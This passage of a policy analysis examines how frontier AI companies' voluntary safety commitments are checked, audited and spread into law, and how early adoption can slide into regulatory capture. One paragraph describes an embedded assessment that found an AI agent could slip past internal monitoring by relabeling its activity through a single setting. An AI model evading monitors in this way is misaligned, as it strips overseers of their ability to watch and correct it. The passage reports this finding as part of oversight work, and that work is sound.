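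King and Lenox (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies, using the figures on toxic releases that American plants must report by law. They found that members improved more slowly than non-members. They explain that without penalties, a company could benefit from the program's reputation and leave the work to others. The finding shows that joining didn't guarantee faster progress, but it doesn't prove that membership slowed companies down, because they chose whether to join.

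The nuclear industry did better. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Rees (1994) credits the institute with a large improvement in safety and attributes its influence partly to how it handles inspections. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect each plant, and the institute shares the results with the industry's chief executives, so a badly run plant embarrasses its owner in front of people whose opinion matters.

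A government regulator also backs the institute. The institute had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty, and the institute's criticism then had far more influence.

Finally, the utilities have a strong interest in one another's safety. Rees called his book *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. The utilities also have a financial interest, because the law requires all reactor owners to contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance.

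| Feature | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Members assessed themselves | Regular visits that include peers | A few pilots, with yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Government backing | Regulators enforced pollution law but not the program's codes | A regulator can shut a plant | State attorneys general and the European Commission can seek or impose fines |
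| Shared exposure to an accident | Mostly reputation | Reputation, regulation and a shared duty to pay | Reputation and regulation |
| Data for comparing companies | Toxic releases, reported by law | Inspection results and plant records | Very little, though incident reporting has begun |

Frontier AI shares some of the conditions that made the nuclear institute work. The companies are few and well known, and a catastrophe caused by one would probably bring stricter rules for all. Governments can already punish some broken promises. The US government has also shown that it can stop a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026. But the department acted under export-control rules on national security grounds, so it wasn't enforcing a safety framework.

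The main difference from nuclear power is that AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a company may gain business when a rival has to withdraw a model. Most American utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies and lost nothing by teaching one another to run a reactor safely. AI companies will be slower to let one another's engineers inspect their systems, so independent assessors will probably have to do the inspections that peers do in nuclear power. Without independent assessors, AI companies' commitments look more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program.

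### A procedure for an outside judge

A journalist, investor or official can check a company's promises without special access:

1. Save a dated copy of the promise in its exact words.
2. Turn it into a question with a yes-or-no answer, and write down who must act, by when, and what evidence would settle it. If this proves impossible, record the promise as untestable.
3. Search the company's publications, then ask the company for whatever is missing. Set a deadline and publish the reply.
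4. Compare each new version of the document with the last. Note any "will" that has become "may", any number or named body that has disappeared, and any model release close to the change.
5. Record each promise as done, not done, not disclosed, not yet due or untestable.

Two people should do the scoring separately, because a single scorer's verdicts would be much less reliable than they look. Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed on almost a quarter of their judgments, even with written criteria.

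The table applies the method to four promises from this section.

| Promise | Test | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, to the White House: external red-teaming | Did outside experts test its leading model? | OpenAI's own documents show that they did | Done |
| Zhipu, at Seoul: publish a safety framework | Could the public read one by February 10, 2025? | None, even by June 2026 | Not done |
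| xAI, in its framework: share evaluation results | Did Grok 4 come with a report of its results? | xAI released it without a model card | Not done at release |
| Meta, to the White House: guard weights against insiders | Did it have an insider-threat program by the end of 2024? | No public description | Not disclosed |

A company's score can change a great deal depending on whether "not disclosed" is counted as "not done". Suppose a company has made 20 promises. Public evidence shows that it kept nine and broke three, and there is no evidence either way on the other eight. Counting those eight as broken gives the company 45%, but its true score could be as high as 85% if it kept them all. The judge should publish the full range of 45% to 85%, which will narrow if the company answers questions.

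A company's refusal to answer a question counts more heavily against it when the answer would reveal little. Saying whether it has an insider-threat program gives away very little, so a refusal to say counts against it, but the company has a much better excuse for not describing how the program detects people. Changes in a company's willingness to answer are also worth recording. In 2026, for example, xAI failed to return the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time since the institute's index began.

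### What reviewers and embedded assessors add

Some promises will stay in the "not disclosed" column until someone outside the company sees its private records. In a third-party compliance review, an outside firm reads the framework, examines those records, interviews staff, and reports whether the company did what it said. The reviewer can confirm that an insider-threat program exists without telling the public how it works.

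Of the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues rated, G42 made the firmest commitment, promising a yearly external audit of compliance. Anthropic's yearly review covers only procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that the company ran a required test without judging whether the test was good. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not an audit of whether it follows the framework as a whole. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

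*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedded assessors as independent evaluators who usually work in a company's offices and have much the same access to systems, staff and documents as its own risk assessors. Embedded assessors can test whether a safeguard works, while a compliance reviewer may only confirm that it exists.

METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. The evaluator found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. One part of the monitoring covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An agent could relabel its activity by changing a single setting and avoid the monitoring entirely. No published document would have revealed this gap, and Anthropic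 would have truthfully told a reviewer who asked that it monitored its agents.

The other assessment followed the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating how its agents had behaved. They could not query the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant infrastructure. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the published report, apart from an agreed description of its scope and terms.

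The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors, and Amodei has promised them ongoing access. Charnock and colleagues set out what would make such promises meaningful:

- Assessors stay continuously, because companies change their internal systems too quickly for occasional visits.
- They publish a detailed report at least every three months and keep control of what it says.
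- The company may remove sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the assessors say whether the cuts affect their conclusions.
- Serious concerns that the company leaves unresolved go to its board or another oversight body.
- The company publishes which recommendations it will follow, and reports on its progress.

These terms would also give an outside judge more to check, such as whether each quarterly report appeared. Companies in other industries already accept regulators permanently on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every American nuclear plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

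Employees may watch what they say in front of embedded assessors or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Assessors who spend years in the same office may come to see things as the company does, or hope for a job there. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, making them wait before they can join a company they have assessed, and having colleagues who work elsewhere check their findings. But with rotation, each new assessor must learn the company's systems from scratch, and few people have the skills for the job.

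### Who pays the assessors

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to hire and pay its own auditor, as it will in Illinois. The state bars fees that depend on the findings, and Charnock and colleagues recommend the same for embedded assessors, along with a ban on significant commercial ties. These rules remove the most direct incentive to report favorable findings, but an auditor on a fixed fee still has a reason to please the company, which decides whether to hire it again the next year.

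Donors can pay evaluators instead, and METR relies largely on donations. This makes an evaluator less dependent on the companies, though it may depend on donors who have strong views about AI. Donations may also be too little to keep a team at every major developer all year, which would take far more money than placing one person for three weeks.

Nuclear and banking companies pay much of the cost of their inspections but don't choose their inspectors. Utilities pay dues to their institute, and federal regulators charge fees to the plants and banks they supervise but employ the inspectors themselves. AI developers could set up a similar arrangement before any law requires it by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the assessors. A developer could still refuse to pay, which everyone would notice, but it couldn't choose a more lenient assessor.

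## How early adoption spreads to other firms and jurisdictions

One careful company can protect the public only from its own models, so much of the case for early adoption depends on the pressure it puts on other companies. For example, a developer that refuses to pay for independent assessors stands out only if other developers are paying for them. A practice can spread from one company to its rivals, and from companies to governments, by several routes, some of which work much better than others.

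### From one company to its rivals

Early adoption spreads most visibly when firms copy each other because the public compares them. After Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, journalists and campaigners could ask other developers for theirs, and OpenAI published one three months later. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

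Comparison with peers does more to get companies to publish a safety framework than to improve its contents, because it is easy to see whether a framework exists but takes careful reading to find that nobody is in charge of it. On governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk and who checks them, the median company scores 20%, while a company that copied its best peer on every criterion would score 75%. Only Anthropic describes in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit.

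Customers can spread a practice by requiring it in their contracts. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* predicts that risk assessments and transparency reports will become normal requirements in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, leading start-ups to adopt them voluntarily. If this happens, the practices could reach companies too small for the state laws to cover. Customers care more about their own data than about strangers' safety, so their contracts will spread data protections further than public safety measures.

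Insurers have a better reason to care about harm to third parties, because they pay when a policyholder is liable for it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, audits AI agents against its own standard before insuring them. But an insurer never pays more than the policy's limit. If that limit is $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $200 million or $200 billion, so it has little reason to demand precautions against the larger one. Insurers will probably push hardest for precautions against frequent, moderate losses, whereas safety frameworks mostly address rare, enormous ones.

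Employees take practices with them when they change jobs, which is easy in California, where most agreements not to work for a competitor are void. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, joined Anthropic in 2024. People outside the companies also spread practices. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic developed its first framework with METR, which published a general proposal for such policies later the same month. Paul Christiano, who founded the organization from which METR grew, joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. It is hard to say how much this route matters, because nobody records which practices a new employee brings.

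Industry bodies can spread one company's practices to others. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to Zhang and colleagues, all six have agreed to share information about risks and safety. The forum has also published an analysis of what safety frameworks have in common, which saves newcomers some work. But reluctant members also have to agree, so shared standards tend to require less than the most careful member already does.

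Finally, a company that follows a rule shows that compliance is possible. Stelling and colleagues point out that one developer's commitment is evidence against the claim that such commitments are impractical. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), the trade group NetChoice argued against an audit requirement by telling legislators that there were "no recognized auditing standards, certified auditors or established methodologies" for frontier models. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the argument weak. A developer that had already commissioned and published such an audit could have answered it with an example. One company's success would not show that a small firm could afford an audit, but the Illinois requirement applies only to large developers.

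### The Brussels effect

A rule that binds companies in one place can change what they do elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the best-known version the Brussels effect. In its de facto form, companies apply EU rules worldwide because that is simpler than running two systems. In its de jure form, other governments copy the rules into their own law. Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto form:

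- The market is large enough that companies will not abandon it.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- Companies cannot escape the rules by moving, because the rules apply to whatever they sell to people in the market.
- Companies cannot cheaply split their product or conduct into a version for that market and a version for everyone else.

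Frontier AI meets most of these conditions. Europe is a rich market of about 450 million people, and the AI Act applies to models sold there wherever the developer trained them. CSIS finds that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state does. The regulator's capacity is less certain, since its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models are only a few months old.

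In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's AI Act to have some de facto effect, meaning that companies would follow its rules outside the EU. They thought this was especially likely for large American technology companies whose systems the act would classify as high-risk. They also expected some de jure effect, meaning that other jurisdictions would adopt similar rules. They were writing before the release of ChatGPT, while the act was still a draft. In their analysis, the de facto effect depends heavily on how much it costs to maintain two versions of a system and how early in development the versions have to diverge.

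If that idea holds for frontier models, a rule is more likely to spread when it covers something a company can't easily vary by country. A developer is unlikely to train a second model for Europe, so a European rule that shapes training will affect the model everyone uses. Tests for dangerous capabilities done in Europe also apply to the model Americans use, because it is the same model. Security is just as hard to separate by country, since a thief who copies the weights in Virginia has also copied the model used in Europe. Companies can easily vary filters, terms of use, features and launch dates by country, because these come at the end of development.

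Companies sometimes vary their products by jurisdiction. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, its license did not give people and companies based in the EU rights to the versions that could interpret images. Apple opened the iPhone to rival app stores in Europe that year to comply with an EU law, but not in the United States. In both cases, a European rule or uncertainty about one changed what was available in Europe but not elsewhere.

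The de jure effect has a mixed record in the United States. Colorado's first AI law resembled the EU's act in imposing special duties for high-risk systems, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) borrows from the EU more directly. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, which is separate from SB 315, in February. It would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as the developer published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could satisfy the publishing condition by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

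OpenAI had asked California to accept the same two alternatives in 2025. The match shows that European rules can enter American law because companies find them convenient, without any legislator trying to copy Europe, though it does not prove that OpenAI's request inspired the bill.

### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel described a related process, the California effect, in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them because they could not give up the state's customers. In 1990 Congress moved the national standards towards California's. German carmakers, which already built cleaner cars for the American market, supported stricter limits in Europe, where some of their competitors were less prepared. The effect therefore needs a large market with a strict rule, and companies that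 already meet that rule and want it to bind their rivals.

Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53, whose requirements largely matched its own practices, as Brookings reports. It also supported an AI safety bill in Illinois. In a statement on the sponsor's official page, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, said the company was "proud to have been the first AI lab to support this bill."

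In his signing statement, California's governor also described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states to follow, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

OpenAI explicitly aims to spread AI laws from state to state, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, argues that states can create a de facto national standard by passing laws that mirror one another. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reports that he turned to the states because the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was foundering, and that he is seeking laws "that the industry can live with".

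Unlike Vogel's carmakers, who wanted to bring their rivals up to a stricter rule, OpenAI mainly wants every state to have the same rule. Lehane names three essential elements (a published framework with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits) and warns against "policy creep" beyond them. A company that supports a standard on these terms helps to spread it but also to limit what it requires.

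Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three state laws are. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as "essentially a national framework", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging patchwork. A developer can use one safety framework document in all three states, but the rules for reporting incidents and arranging audits are closer to a patchwork.

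Federal proposals have also drawn on the state laws. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would codify recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, the House draft that would preempt state laws but keep their core requirements. CSIS notes that the draft also borrows a system of independent verification organizations from laws in Virginia and Connecticut.

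### How the safety framework became law

Safety frameworks have spread further than any other voluntary practice in AI. The table shows how they spread, from the first company documents to the Illinois act.

| Step | What it kept | What it added | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company frameworks, 2023–24 | – | Danger thresholds, with safeguards tied to them | Any outside enforcement |
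| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Thresholds, safeguards and a promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous | A deadline, and the same promise from 20 companies | A list of dangers to test for |
| EU code, July 2025 | Thresholds, safeguards and holding back | Four named risks, forecasts, incident deadlines and a regulator | A guarantee that the public sees the full text |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Thresholds, safeguards and publication | A legal duty to follow the framework, with fines | A duty to hold back a dangerous model |
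| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Almost all of California's text | Faster incident reports and higher fines for repeat violations | An earlier ban on deploying models that are too risky |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | California's list of topics | A yearly independent audit | A duty to hold back a dangerous model |

In October 2023, weeks after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and just before the first international AI safety summit, the British government, which hosted the summit, published a list of recommended practices for frontier developers. The first was "responsible capability scaling", the government's name for Anthropic's approach. At the Seoul summit the following May, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain what they would do if a model reached one, and "not to develop or deploy a model" at all if safeguards could not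 keep the risk below the threshold.

The EU made the framework much more specific. Its AI Act gives developers of the most capable models only four broad duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting incidents, and protecting it against attack. The code of practice turned these duties into a framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that current models have not reached. Zhang and colleagues explain that developers must also estimate when they might pass their highest tier, so that authorities can prepare. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers send the full document to the regulator, but the public may see only a summary.

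California reached the framework by a different path. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report appeared in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the new bill as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations and calls it "very light-touch". The bill only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and then to do what they said.

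The bill became lighter as it moved through the legislature. To satisfy opponents, its authors made changes including these:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.
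- They made risk assessments of models used inside the company confidential.

Three advocacy groups (Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while TechNet and two other trade groups opposed it unless it was amended.

Legislators used AI companies' voluntary safety practices as a model for California's SB 53. In the findings of the statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they write that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. They therefore concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardized.

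The clearest case of spread between jurisdictions is New York's decision to replace much of its own design with California's. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. According to CSIS, an earlier version of the act covered models costing at least $100 million in computing power, as well as "distilled" models, which developers train on a stronger model's outputs. The final act drops the cost test and the reference to distillation and uses California's thresholds instead. Zhang and colleagues call the text of the two laws nearly identical, and New York's even repeats California's sentence about what developers had already established.

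Illinois copied other states' laws more openly. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says that the act is modeled on the California and New York laws. The text of SB 315 that the Illinois General Assembly published before final passage lists the same ten topics for a safety framework as California's law, in the same order and almost the same words. Another Illinois bill repeats California's closing finding that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and changes "Legislature" to "General Assembly" in its statement of intent.

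The main addition in Illinois is a yearly audit, which the official pages of both parties in the state senate confirm. Under the bill, the auditor's report must include any material departures from the requirements and a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. It must also provide its risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can check its claims more easily.

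A clause in the Illinois text could spread independent audits further. California lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state approves that rule. Illinois offers a similar option, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. If Congress wants to give developers a single rule without overriding the states, it has a reason to include audits.

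The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments said that a developer would hold back a model it could not make safe. The duty to write a plan and follow it spread into American law, but none of the three state laws requires developers to hold back unsafe models. Companies were also moving away from that commitment. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, a month before New York's final amendment. METR's policy director, whom Zhang and colleagues quote, feared that giving up such clear thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises too gradually for anyone to react.

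### Where the spread stopped

Most of the leading American companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the EU code in the summer of 2025, as did Mistral in France. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. No Chinese developer was on the European Commission's first list of signatories.

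Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it still has to prove that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that developers that haven't signed compare their own measures with the code's, so the code serves as a benchmark even for them.

That has mattered more since August 2, 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, the maximum fine would be almost $5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The new powers do not yet cover every model in use, because developers have until August 2027 to bring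 models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

Several companies that signed commitments with governments at Seoul, including all three Chinese signatories, never published the framework they had promised. But in December 2024, seventeen of China's leading developers, among them Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. The developers promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 called for more attention to misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

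China also has a detailed template for a framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. However, Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of policy documents which found that Chinese developers acknowledge the American practice of defining and testing for dangerous capabilities but have not systematically adopted it.

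The practice has spread slowly in China because developers there already answer to a binding regime with other priorities. Since August 2023, public-facing generative models that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment before release, covering areas including "core socialist values", discrimination and reliability. Companies put their effort into the standards that accompany these rules. The Future of Life Institute notes that DeepSeek helped to draft a national standard on generative AI security that doesn't mention frontier risks.

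Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which makes a Western-style framework harder to follow. Such frameworks often rely on monitoring how people use a model and restricting access when something goes wrong. A developer can't do either once people are running copies on their own computers. It would have to find every serious danger before release, and its only strong safeguard would be to withhold the weights. The pressures American companies put on each other are also weaker in this case, because someone who downloads a model for free has no contract with the developer that could require an audit.

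### How much early adopters caused

Companies and legislators may have been reacting to the same events. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and within a year prominent scientists had warned of catastrophe, President Biden had issued his executive order, and governments had met in Britain to discuss the danger. Anthropic's framework and the later laws could each have resulted from that alarm. If so, the laws might have passed even if no company had acted first.

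This fits CSIS's point that the same people helped shape many of the texts, a process it calls "coevolution". Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the group that wrote the EU code's section on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice chair of another of the code's working groups and coauthored the report behind SB 53.

Shared alarm explains why governments acted, but it explains less well which rules they chose. They had other options in 2023. OpenAI was publicly calling for the government to license powerful models, and SB 1047 soon proposed a shutdown mechanism and duties for operators of computing clusters. Almost none of this became law, but the safety framework did. Three kinds of evidence can help show whether the companies' example made the difference.

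When legislators cite company practice, as they did in California and New York, it is good evidence that they knew about the companies' frameworks and built on them, but weaker evidence that the frameworks persuaded them. Legislators who had already settled on a modest bill would also have a strong reason to point out that companies were doing most of what it required.

Timing gives a better test of whether company practice or alarm about AI shaped the rules, especially in Europe. When negotiators settled the AI Act's main terms in December 2023, only one or two developers had published a framework, and none of the Act's four duties for developers of the most capable models requires one. The drafters of the code finished in July 2025, after the Seoul promise and after many companies had published frameworks, and they made the framework the code's centerpiece. Alarm was high both times, but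 frameworks were common only by the second. CSIS also cites Oxford researchers who compared the companies' frameworks with the code and found a great deal of alignment.

Developers seem to have supplied the central idea and governments much of the detail, including the computing threshold from Biden's executive order and the 72-hour deadline from SB 1047. CSIS argues that the order, rather than anything from the EU, was the first influential document on governing frontier AI.

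The third sign of influence is a company that changes only after a rival does, and the evidence for this is mixed. Of the twelve companies with frameworks, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published one before the Seoul summit. The other nine waited until companies had made a promise to governments, and most of them published close to the deadline. If Anthropic's example alone had been enough, more of them should have followed in the eight months before Seoul. Instead, the example gave governments something specific to request, and that request led the other companies to publish.

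OpenAI's reversal on audits is better evidence that rivalry spreads standards between firms. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that requirements such as third-party evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation. Two years later it endorsed the Illinois bill, after Anthropic had. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised.

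But OpenAI had other reasons to act. It wanted states to settle on one template, and it was having trouble in Washington. Its own accidents may have mattered later. Forkast links the company's endorsement of further California safety bills to the Hugging Face breach. If so, the cause was again alarm rather than competition.

The audit requirement also shows that a rule can become law before companies have adopted it. Illinois legislators kept the requirement despite the kind of industry opposition that had removed it from New York's act, and the obvious difference is that two leading developers supported them. A company's public support for a rule may therefore influence legislators in some of the ways that early adoption would, although only early adoption can show that an audit is practical.

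Michigan will provide another test of whether early adoption influences legislation, because the audit requirement in its pending bill may not survive. A developer that wants to influence the outcome could commission an audit in 2027 and send the legislature the report and the audit's cost. If legislators then kept the requirement and cited that audit as their reason, it would be hard to attribute their decision to general alarm about AI.

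## When early adoption serves the companies that shape the rules

A developer that commissioned an audit before Michigan's legislators voted might help them pass a better law. It would also encourage them to require audits, which it had already paid for and its competitors had not. Critics of the leading AI companies suspect that these companies often adopt standards early to gain this kind of advantage. They call it regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense.

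### How to recognize capture

The best-known statement of the theory is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). It argues that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Only the state can compel people, so industries try to use its power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Keeping competitors out can be worth more than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it.

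Stigler supported the theory with data on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened the railroads mainly on short hauls, and states where the average rail haul was short tended to set stricter limits.

A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket criticizes Stigler for overclaiming. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to his method as well. He inferred the purpose of a rule from who gained by it, but almost every rule leaves somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They think that a person who alleges capture should establish three things:

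- **Public interest:** what the public interest requires, stated clearly enough that someone could prove the statement wrong.
- **Shift:** that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
- **Intent:** that the industry deliberately pushed for this change, and did so effectively enough to explain a good part of it.

An industry's motive for capturing a regulator does not prove that it did so. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president, in a letter, not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view and protect them from harsher laws. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have often quoted as proof of capture, contains only a prediction by an observer with a stake in the outcome.

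Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture is strict. They accept that it will miss some real cases, since companies seldom write down that they want to harm the public, but they think people currently diagnose capture far too often.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry has made a rule worse than it should be, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the rule or starting again. In the same book, Moss and Carpenter say they suspect strong capture is far less common. If so, the usual remedy for a captured AI law would be to amend it.

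Stigler worried about companies using regulation to keep out competitors, which Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture. They think corrosive capture, in which companies weaken rules or their enforcement, has caused more alarm in recent decades.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with a price war, in which a company loses money now in the hope of ruining a rival and gaining later. Raising a rival's costs can benefit the company at once, even if the rival survives. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

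The model has one dominant company and many small ones. When the small companies' costs go up, they supply less and the market price rises. The dominant company gains if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a rule adds $2 a month per subscriber to small developers' costs and 10 cents to the dominant company's. If the market price then rises by $1 a month, the dominant company makes an extra 90 cents per subscriber, and every customer pays $1 more.

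The duties in frontier AI laws mostly impose fixed costs. A safety framework or an audit costs roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a million. The table shows how a duty costing $10 million a year would affect three hypothetical companies that each made a profit of 15% of revenue before the duty applied.

| Yearly revenue | Duty as a share of revenue | Profit before | Profit after |
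|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $1,500 million | $1,490 million |
| $500 million | 2% | $75 million | $65 million |
| $50 million | 20% | $7.5 million | Loss of $2.5 million |

The smallest company might have to close. But the largest would pay $10 million too, and at a 15% margin it would need about $67 million in new sales to recover that money, which is more than the smallest company's whole revenue. So the largest company would gain only if the duty drove out several competitors or stopped a future one from growing.

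Early adoption changes this calculation. A company that already spends the $10 million, and would keep spending it anyway, loses nothing when the duty becomes law, and it benefits from any sales it then wins from struggling competitors. So a company that adopted a rule for good reasons can gain a selfish reason to make it compulsory. It can also fairly complain that it is paying for safety while its competitors are not. An outsider who sees the company lobbying for the law cannot easily tell why it is doing so.

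Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that economists have mostly studied variable costs, which rise with each unit sold. A fixed cost doesn't make an extra sale more expensive, so a small developer that survives has little reason to raise its prices. The harm comes when companies close or never start. One way to test whether an AI law protects the leading companies is therefore to count the developers that leave or stay out of the market after it passes.

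A rule can have this effect without anyone intending it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective much more easily than small ones can. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the financial crisis, led many smaller banks to leave the industry. Both sets of rules may still do more good than harm, and by Carpenter and Moss's standard, such a side effect isn't capture.

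### Setting the rule at what the leader already does

Legislators who want to know whether a precaution is feasible have to ask someone who has tried it. If only one company has, its answer may determine how much the law requires. Suppose the company pays for one outside review a year and tells legislators that quarterly reviews would be unworkable. It may believe this, but nobody else has the experience to contradict it, so the law requires one review a year. Through this form of information capture, the company has turned its own practice into the legal standard.

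A leading company can also weaken a standard just by knowing more than the regulator, without committing first as the leader did in Lutz and colleagues' model. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI is prone to regulatory capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Policymakers look to the dominant companies for expertise, although those companies have a stake in the rules.

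Shutting the companies out would also have a downside, because regulators might learn less if the industry had no way to influence them. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a formal model in which an industry can shift a regulator's preferences, and the chance to win that influence can lead the industry to produce more of the information that makes for better policy.

It would be better if legislators did not depend on one company for this information. If several early adopters try different versions of a rule, legislators can compare the results. A single early adopter can provide some of the same benefit by publishing what the rule cost, what went wrong, and what a stricter version would have required. Outside assessors who control their own reports can also provide this information, so that legislators don't have to rely on the company's candor.

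### A company that profited from a good rule

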